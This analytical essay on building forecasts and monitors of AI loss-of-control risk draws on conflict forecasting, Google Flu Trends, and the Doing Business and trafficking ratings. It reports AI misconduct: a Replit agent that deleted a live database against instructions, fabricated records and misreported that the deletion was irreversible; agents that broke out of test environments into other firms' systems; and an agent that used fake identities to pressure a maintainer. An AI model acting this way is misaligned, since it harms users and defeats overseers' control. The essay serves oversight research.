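The Political Instability Task Force published one of the best-known forecasting models in political science. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues report that it distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years in advance, with over 80% accuracy. Instability included civil wars and the collapse of democratic governments. The model used only four variables:

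- the type of regime, in five categories based on Polity's components
- infant mortality, as a sign of poverty and weak government
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- state-led discrimination against a minority.

Goldstone and colleagues used a case-control design, which medical researchers developed to study rare diseases. They compared each country where instability began with three countries that were stable in the same year. This saves a great deal of work, but it makes crises a quarter of the sample. In such a sample, a model with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right in 57% of its alarms. Among all countries in all years, where such crises begin far less often, most of the same model's alarms would be false. "Over 80% accuracy" is correct, but it does not mean that four out of five warnings come true.

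They also tested the model on later years they had held back, and most of the crises occurred in countries it had ranked among the riskiest fifth. That is a good result for a model with only four variables. However, infant mortality and discrimination change slowly, so a country can stay in the riskiest fifth for a decade, and the model is much better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when one will break down.

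Its strongest predictor also calls for some caution. The most dangerous type of regime was a partial democracy with factional politics, and the factional category is the one in which Vreeland found political violence. Measuring the regime two years before the crisis keeps the crisis out of the predictor, but the predictor can still reflect earlier violence, or the knowledge of what came next that coders had when they graded past years.

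### What event data adds to recent history

ViEWS draws on far more data than the Task Force did. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that runs it with Uppsala University, reports that ViEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Because some wars last for years, repeating the previous year's list of the ten deadliest countries would also have got several right, and PRIO doesn't give that comparison.

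Hegre and colleagues make such comparisons. In an earlier ViEWS competition, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths. Most of the teams' models did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss the outbreak of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

For the newer contest, Hegre and colleagues asked for a whole range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because a single number can hide a small chance of disaster. A 99% chance of no deaths with a 1% chance of 120 has the same average as a 40% chance of none with a 60% chance of two. Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better:

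score = sum over every possible count of (forecast chance of that count or fewer − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the actual number of deaths was that count or fewer, and 0 otherwise. The first three columns of figures below follow their worked example, and the last adds a more realistic mix of months.

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die | Average of the two | Average if 101 people die in one month out of ten |
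|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.0 | 81.8 | 41.4 | 9.1 |
| 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If one month in ten is terrible, a forecast that gives each month a 10% chance of being terrible is exactly right about the odds and will easily beat a more alarmist forecast over a long run. After only one quiet month and one terrible one, however, the alarmist forecast looks better. Because there are few serious AI incidents to test forecasts against, the worse forecaster can end up with the better record.

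*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) makes a more recent comparison. Schincariol, who also entered the ViEWS contest, built a model that uses only past deaths. It finds earlier conflicts that spread in a similar pattern and bases its forecast on what happened next in them. In Africa and the Middle East, it was more accurate than an established ViEWS model that uses many other variables. On the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, seven map squares had more than seven deaths. ViEWS predicted 19 such squares and Schincariol's model predicted eight, so at most 37% of the squares that ViEWS marked can have been right.

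Schincariol's model forecasts only for areas with deaths in the previous 12 months, so it cannot give warning of a new war.

Deaths recorded by UCDP are themselves event data, and other events and news seem to add little to them where there has been recent fighting. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) notes that the most powerful predictors in existing work are all versions of conflict history, and that news articles concentrate on national events and cover local ones poorly. Recent history is also used as a benchmark for new models. One benchmark in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) simply treats a map square's death tolls from the past 12 months as 12 equally likely forecasts.

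News is more useful where there is no recent violence to extrapolate from. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used the topics of more than four million newspaper articles to forecast conflict in previously peaceful countries. They found the forecasts useful even after accounting for false alarms. This is encouraging for people monitoring AI risk, because a first AI catastrophe would be more like the outbreak of a war than its continuation. But Mueller and Rauh's model could learn from the news that preceded many past outbreaks.

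Even a good forecast can arrive late. In late 2025, PRIO's forecast of deaths in Sudan during 2026 more than doubled within a month, to 4,300. By then, UCDP had recorded about 7,200 deaths there in 2025. PRIO called the forecast a clear warning bell, and it may have helped aid agencies plan. But much of the increase must have reflected violence that had already happened.

### A signal that drifted

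Google Flu Trends had the opposite problem. It was quick but became inaccurate. From 2008, Google estimated how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness by counting searches associated with flu. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks longer. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues showed that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the official figure.

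Lazer and colleagues suggested two main causes. Google had picked its search terms from some 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some terms probably tracked winter rather than flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further health searches to people who looked up a symptom. Such changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill.

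The comparison with a simple rule was again revealing. Forecasters often express it as skill:

skill = 1 − (forecast's average error / simple rule's average error)

Projecting the CDC's slightly old figures forward gave an average error of 0.311. Google's search-based estimates had an average error of 0.486, a skill of −56% relative to that projection. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.232, a skill of 25%. The searches contained useful information, but they improved on the projection only when continually corrected with the CDC's figures.

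An AI monitor that counts posts on X also depends on the platform's design. If X began to show users more posts about rogue agents, the count could rise even if the agents had not changed. Lazer and colleagues could catch the drift because the CDC kept counting patients, but nobody keeps an equivalent measure of how close AI systems are to escaping human control.

### IST's seven indicators and six levels

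IST's framework of February 2026 doesn't estimate a probability. The method that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed from the intelligence services is called indications and warning. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred. An indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming: pursuing misaligned goals covertly while appearing aligned
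- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight
- deception: creating false beliefs through lies or omissions
- self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or data beyond what was allowed
- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but was never the intended one
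- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing alignment during use.

The indications then determine a warning level. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Level | Name | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
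| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

The scale is easy to understand and sensibly separates behaviour in a laboratory from behaviour in deployed systems. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't define "isolated" or "widespread", even in their glossary. Ten incidents in a month might count as isolated if agents carried out a billion tasks, but as widespread if the incidents affected ten companies' products. The scale also has no time window, so it isn't clear whether two incidents three years apart form a pattern.

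An example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how widely readings of their levels can differ. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in this case, as well as concealment and real damage. The case therefore meets three of the four conditions for level 4, but it was also a single, quickly contained incident, which matches their description of level 2. They decline to say which level the world is at.

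The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the three, offers a simpler test. Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The Replit case stays below level 4 by that test. This rule is better than counting indicators because irreversibility is what people fear, but it is harder to apply from news reports, since it often becomes clear only afterwards whether a situation was reversible.

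A level could probably never fall. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any indications, and level 1 that they have appeared only in research. Once somebody documents an incident in a deployed system, neither condition can be true again unless old incidents expire, and the framework has no rule for that. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model, but those describe how likely an attack is, so officials can lower them when the threat recedes, and have several times. A scale that can only rise will eventually be near the top whatever happens, and people will stop paying attention to it.

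### The August rating

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied the scale to three incidents, which its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places at level 2. The last column below shows the highest level the February table would allow if meeting a single condition were enough.

| Incident | Indicators that IST found | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 3 |
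| Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's evaluations | Unauthorised resource acquisition | 2 |
| In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on its maintainer | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 4 |

IST's explanation also changes the test for level 2. In February, level 2 required either isolated incidents in deployment or several research findings on the same indicator. In August, IST wrote that incidents reach level 2 when they both move into real systems and point to the same indicator.

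The level 2 rating may be a sound judgement by people who know the subject well, but it doesn't follow from the published rules. There is a reasonable case for it. The maintainer refused the malicious code, the UK institute found no evidence of harm, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion. All three incidents began in tests with some safety filters switched off. But IST stresses that the incidents had the same enabling conditions and the same main indicator at two different companies, which sounds more like the "consistent patterns" of level 3 than like isolated cases.

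IST's rating came too late to warn of these incidents. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dates from April, and OpenAI's agents were already planning their attack in early May. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, so it could have started and ended between two issues of a monthly monitor. IST could rate only what the companies and the UK institute had disclosed, which made its lead time for these incidents negative. The rating could still give warning of later and worse ones.

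More evidence soon came from *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository. The paper notes that AI safety researchers have largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and proposes a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. The disagreement affects the level because better security could reduce the risk quickly if the main fault was a badly sealed test environment, while each more capable model could increase it if the fault was in the models' goals.

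IST's August rating appears to be its latest. On 3 December it returned to the subject with *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, in which Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities. If so, a steady level 2 could mean either that the danger is stable or that it is growing undetected.

The Loss of Control Observatory's 306 incidents in July neither support nor contradict IST's rating of level 2. The Observatory counts episodes that users post on X and excludes companies' internal tests, while IST's rating is a judgement about three selected incidents, all of which came from tests. IST's categories are also so broad that its level can stay the same through a summer of break-ins.

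Clearer thresholds are possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss of control by its severity and persistence. Its lowest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. A dollar threshold leaves out much that matters, but two analysts can check whether an event passed it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so even if the indicator's level were perfectly consistent, officials would still have to decide how to respond to it.

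### Validation without a catastrophe

All the tests of conflict forecasts depend on wars that happened. AI has not caused a catastrophe of the kind that IST's level 5 describes, so nobody can calculate the recall of a system meant to predict one. Every alarm so far counts as false, and a system that never raised an alarm would have made no errors.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one had been 26% in each of the past ten years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Ten years without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only very high annual risks, and they are even weaker evidence about next year if AI systems are changing fast.

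A monitor can partly test its scores by using them to forecast near-term outcomes, such as how many times an AI agent will break into a system without permission in the next quarter, or how many serious incidents companies will report to regulators. If the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that next quarter will match the last, the scores contain some information about the future. Such tests take little work and would expose a useless score within a year or two.

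These tests can't show that the score would foresee a catastrophe. Small and large failures may have different causes, so a company that fixes the causes of common small failures may leave the cause of a rare large one in place. A sufficiently deceptive system might even cause fewer visible incidents before a catastrophe, in which case a falling count would be a sign of danger. Conflict models have a milder form of this problem, as many predict the course of existing wars quite well but miss the start of new ones.

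A monitor can also publish dated forecasts and let others score them. An earlier draft of the ViEWS article, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), set out the task before the results were known, so nobody could adjust a model or a measure to fit them. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, not by exaggerating a risk to get attention or playing it down to avoid trouble. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 0%.

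But forecasts of rare events take a long time to score. A monitor that asks five questions every quarter has 20 forecasts after a year. If it gives each event a 10% chance and is exactly right, there is still a 12% chance that none of them happens, and critics would call it alarmist. For a danger with a true chance of 1% a year, no realistic number of forecasts would show whether the estimate was right. A good record on common events is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about rarer ones, but it doesn't test the forecast of catastrophe itself.

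The remaining option is to agree in advance what evidence would change the level. Bayes's theorem gives the rule for updating:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is high / chance of the evidence if it is low)

Suppose a panel gives a 5% chance that the danger is high. It agrees beforehand on how likely it is that, within a year, an AI system will keep a copy of itself running on an outside server for a week. The panel puts the chance at 60% if the danger is high and 6% if it is low. If the event happens, the panel's estimate that the danger is high rises from 5% to 34%. If a year passes without it, the estimate falls to about 2%, provided that somebody would have noticed the event. People who start from very different estimates of the danger can still agree on the 60% and the 6%, and if they do, their estimates must at least move in the same direction.

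IST could turn this into a rule without using probabilities. For example, level 3 might require five incidents of unauthorised access by an agent within 90 days, involving at least three developers. The level would return to 2 after 180 days with fewer than two such incidents, as long as companies were still reporting them. These numbers are arbitrary, but everyone would know them before the next incident.

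Such a rule can't anticipate everything. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that "unknown unknowns" dominate this risk, and that AI systems may act faster than people can respond. A monitor should therefore let its analysts override the rule when something happens that nobody had listed. It should then publish both the level they chose and the level the rule would have given.

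## Keeping a monitor independent and its record stable

A company or government with a bad score can fix the problem, change what the coders look at without fixing the problem, or release less information. Any of these may improve the score, so the score alone doesn't show which one happened.

### Countries on a watch list

Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that sorts countries into three tiers by how well their governments fight human trafficking. In 2004 it added a watch list between the second and third tiers. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied when about 160 countries made every form of trafficking a crime.

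In any given year, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as a country outside it, after adjusting for civil liberties, the laws of neighbouring countries and other influences. Countries on the watch list acted faster than those in the second tier. A country that fell to the watch list or below for the first time was about twice as likely to pass a law three years later. American aid had little effect by itself. Officials cared about the ratings. For example, when Pakistan moved off the watch list, its interior ministry issued a press release crediting its minister.

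This is fairly good evidence that a rating can change policy. Kelley and Simmons looked for signs that the State Department had picked countries that were about to act anyway and found almost none, though they acknowledge that their statistics can't prove causation. But they measured laws, not arrests or rescued victims, so a government that passed a law and never enforced it would count as a success in their data.

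A lack of information could keep a country out of the same report. Until 2009, the State Department included a country only if the department had reliable evidence of a significant problem, which it defined as more than 100 cases. Kelley and Simmons found that countries with more missing data entered the report later. The report also prompted many governments to start collecting figures on trafficking, which most had previously not collected or not shared. If an AI monitor asked companies about incidents every quarter, they might likewise look harder for them, and the monitor's count would rise.

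### How China kept its rank

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked 191 countries by their rules for small and medium-sized firms. The ranking mattered to governments, and the Bank cited the report in justifying or designing projects worth $15.5 billion in loans.

Governments could improve their rank without helping firms. Lawyers, accountants and other experts told the Bank how long each procedure would take an imaginary firm that obeyed every rule. The Bank also surveyed real firms. In *Doing Business*, a review that the Bank commissioned, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) cite research that found almost no correlation between the experts' and the firms' figures for the time needed to start a business. They also heard that some governments raised their rank easily by adjusting minor technical rules.

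Bank staff named several countries where they believed government officials had told expert contributors how to answer. In about one case in seven, the Bank had only one or two contributors for a topic in a country, so an official could easily guess who had given an unwelcome answer.

Pressure from inside the World Bank ended the report. In December 2020, the Bank published corrections for four countries (World Bank 2020). The table combines details from Taipei Times (2020) and Alfaro and colleagues.

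| Country | Edition | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Most improved country | Not the most improved |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Not among the ten most improved | Among the ten most improved |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe the Chinese case almost day by day. In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials repeatedly complained to its leaders about China's rank. On 16 October a manager approved the finished report for printing, with China in 85th place. Several attempts to raise the rank followed:

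1. Aides to the Bank's president had the team add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons.
2. The team considered using only the better of the two cities in China's data, but the same rule would have raised competing countries too.
3. A few managers looked for single answers that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They found three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

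The three changes raised China's score by less than one point but lifted it seven places, back to 78th. Machen and colleagues conclude that Georgieva and an adviser pressured the team. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). The investigators found no evidence that the president, Jim Yong Kim, had directly ordered improper changes.

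The managers chose answers on which honest experts could differ. For one of them, they gave China more credit than before for a law on secured loans. Pressure on an AI monitor would also be hardest to detect in ambiguous cases. A coder could defend a score of 0 or 8 for the attack on Shambaugh, depending on who was behind it, so a developer with influence over the monitor would not need to ask anyone to lie. If two coders record their scores before anyone else sees them, any later change can at least be detected.

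Azerbaijan's case shows why the rules should be in writing. A director brought forward a planned change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He told the investigators that the new method was more accurate, which may be true. Staff said the Bank never announced a change and applied it in the same edition, but nobody could produce a written rule against doing so.

The Bank also had a conflict of interest because it sold governments advice on improving their Doing Business results. Saudi Arabia was a major customer for its advisory services. An internal audit found that nine of the 15 staff members had felt pressure to manipulate data and that eight had complied. Many feared for their jobs or, if they were on short contracts, for their right to stay in the United States.

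The two reviews recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and the release of anonymised raw data. Machen and colleagues also suggested that nobody outside the team should see the ranks before the report was final. Alfaro and colleagues wanted to abolish the overall ranking because it encouraged interference and used arbitrary weights to combine unlike things. The World Bank (2021) instead discontinued the whole report on 16 September 2021.

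Dropping a ranking has a drawback, since fear of a bad grade seems to have moved governments to act against trafficking. The argument for dropping it is stronger for a monitor meant mainly to show whether AI risk is rising. The monitor can do that without ranking companies, and companies would then have less reason to interfere.

### What AI companies must report

Journalists and lawyers can usually read a country's laws, but much of the evidence about an AI incident exists only on company computers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need to explain an agent's mistake: activity logs (including the agent's written reasoning), system documentation, and details of the tools it used. Public databases rarely have any of this. Without it, an investigator often can't tell whether an agent misunderstood its user, followed instructions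 that an attacker had hidden in a web page, or failed because of a fault in the surrounding software.

Three laws require some companies to report incidents. The table mainly follows Mengesha and colleagues, who described the law as it stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to combine or publish reports |
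| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No duty to combine or publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | No duty to publish reports |

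Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. They also point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these summaries are confidential.

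SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so on that ground a developer wouldn't have to report an agent that deleted its user's emails or broke into another company's systems. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request government documents. The Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymised, combined information every year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

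That summary would be more useful if the state added how many of the reported incidents had already become public, which it could do without naming a company. Suppose developers report 12 incidents. From that total alone, a monitor couldn't tell whether any were already on its own list, so it couldn't estimate how many it had missed. If the state added that three were already public, the monitor would know that the public record contained a quarter of the incidents serious enough to report.

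Companies have a legal reason to disclose no more than they must. In a talk to the US standards agency NIST in May 2026, McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, called data on accidents and malfunctions "politically challenging" because of product liability. A record that helps engineers fix a fault can also help an injured customer win a lawsuit. McGregor thinks security flaws are commercially simpler, since companies already work together on them. He adds that governments have their own interest in collecting accident data because they use a lot of AI.

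### Scoring the company that says nothing

A plain count of incidents punishes openness. In this invented example, three companies run similar agents, and two of them review their logs and publish the results:

| Company | Runs reviewed | Incidents disclosed | Incidents found by outsiders | Total count | Disclosed incidents per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 0.4 |
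| B | 100,000 | 80 | 3 | 83 | 0.8 |
| C | None published | 0 | 5 | 5 | Unknown |

C looks by far the safest by total count, although outsiders found more incidents there than at A or B. If A and B notice this, they will probably publish less next year.

A monitor could keep incidents disclosed by companies and incidents found by outsiders in separate series, and compare companies only on those found by outsiders. This would remove the penalty for disclosure but not reward it. The AI Safety Index does reward disclosure, by grading companies on how much they share.

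Another approach is to give silent companies an unfavourable default rate until they publish their own. The monitor should fix this default beforehand, for instance at 1 per 1,000 runs, rather than use the highest published rate. Under that rule, C would get B's 0.8, but B could then lower its own rate to 0.4 by ceasing to publish, because A's rate would become the highest published. With a fixed default of 1, A and B both do better by publishing, and so would C if its true rate were below 1. The monitor would have to label the 1 clearly as a default and not as an estimate of how C's agents behave.

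Companies could still choose which runs to review. A company that reviewed only short, simple tasks would find few incidents and publish a misleadingly low rate. An outside auditor would have to draw the runs at random, or at least check how the company drew them. The auditor should also examine what the agents did, not just what they wrote, because Google's accidental penalty for shortcuts made its model less open about them.

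If C starts publishing its incidents, the monitor shouldn't add them to the old total, because the disclosure would look like a rise in risk.

### When past values change

Even an independent monitor has to change its old figures, because reports arrive late, coders find mistakes and rules change. Late reports mean that the count for the latest month is too low at first. Suppose a monitor first publishes a count of 60 incidents for January, and later reports raise it to 100 within a year. Its first count for December is 75. Comparing the two first counts shows a rise of a quarter, and if reports keep arriving at the same pace, December will end up with about 125. A reader who compares December's 75 with January's revised 100 would wrongly see a fall of a quarter. To make the correct comparison, readers need the old figures as the monitor first published them.

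V-Dem issues a new numbered version of its whole dataset every year and keeps the old versions available. Its model estimates the experts' rating standards and the countries' scores together, so new ratings can slightly change a country's score for a year long past, even if nobody has changed a rating for that year. Researchers should therefore measure a trend within a single version and name that version so that others can repeat the work.

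ACLED updates its data every week, sometimes correcting events from years ago. Each event has an identifier and a timestamp for its latest change, and users can request a list of deleted events. Someone who downloads only the newest week and adds it to an old file will keep mistakes that ACLED has since fixed. ACLED's method gets corrections to users faster than V-Dem's, which suits an aid agency, but it makes published findings harder to check because researchers have to save a copy of the data on the day of the analysis. An AI monitor could combine the two methods by updating its list daily and keeping a frozen copy every quarter.

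A correction is more useful if readers can see what it changed. Each log entry should give the event's number, the old and new values, the date and the reason. Readers may want to look more closely at a change made because a developer supplied new evidence than at one that merged two entries about the same lawsuit. The archive of the World Bank's discontinued Doing Business report is a good example, offering the corrected data for all past years next to the reviews that explain what went wrong.

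Changes in method cause bigger breaks in a record than new facts do. The Doing Business indicator on taxes had nine changes of method, made at six different times. Alfaro and colleagues note that the World Bank could not always recalculate earlier years, because nobody had collected the information the new method needed. When ACLED introduced a new set of event types in 2019, it could recode its older events to match. A monitor needs the full text of every report to do the same, and to check whether a new coding model has changed the trend by running it on old reports. It can't rely on finding the text later, because web pages and social media posts often disappear within a few years.

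### When the money stops

The public ICEWS data run from 1995 to April 2023. Their successor, POLECAT, uses the newer PLOVER categories and a different coding program. Its records begin in 2018, so researchers can compare the two over about five years. If POLECAT consistently recorded 1.4 protests for each one in ICEWS, they could join the series by multiplying the older counts by 1.4. If the ratio varied a lot between countries or years, no single multiplier would make the series comparable. Outsiders can't easily recode the earlier years either, because the public ICEWS files contain the codes but not the copyrighted articles.

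The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up the famine-warning network FEWS NET in 1985, and aid organisations use its forecasts to decide where to send food. In late January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, and the network's website went offline with no successor ready. The site returned around the middle of the year. Satellite records of rainfall can fill part of such a gap afterwards, but missing interviews with households and traders are much harder to replace, and late forecasts can't guide decisions that aid organisations have already made.

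Relying on one funder had already exposed FEWS NET to another danger. In December 2024 it withdrew an alert about famine in northern Gaza at USAID's request, after the American ambassador to Israel publicly criticised its estimate of how many people were still there. The estimate may well have been out of date, but the network could have corrected the figure, dated the correction and left the alert online. Withdrawing the alert made it hard for readers to judge whether the objection was technical or political.

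The main AI monitors depend on quite different sources of money:

- **AI Incident Database.** The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs it with the help of volunteers. McGregor's talk at NIST closed with a slide headed "Donations".
- **OECD's monitor.** The OECD gets most of its money from its member governments. This is probably the most stable arrangement, although the same governments buy AI, regulate it and sometimes appear in the incidents.
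- **AI Safety Clock.** IMD launched it from a research centre named after its sponsor, Tonomus, a technology company that belonged to the Saudi development project NEOM.
- **AI Safety Index.** The Future of Life Institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in 2021. The institute doesn't need money from the companies it grades, but it also campaigns for stricter limits on them.

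None of this shows that a funder has influenced a score. A break in the data is the more immediate danger, and the AI Incident Database is the most exposed to it. If its donations ended and its editors stopped work, MIT's tracker would also stop receiving new events.
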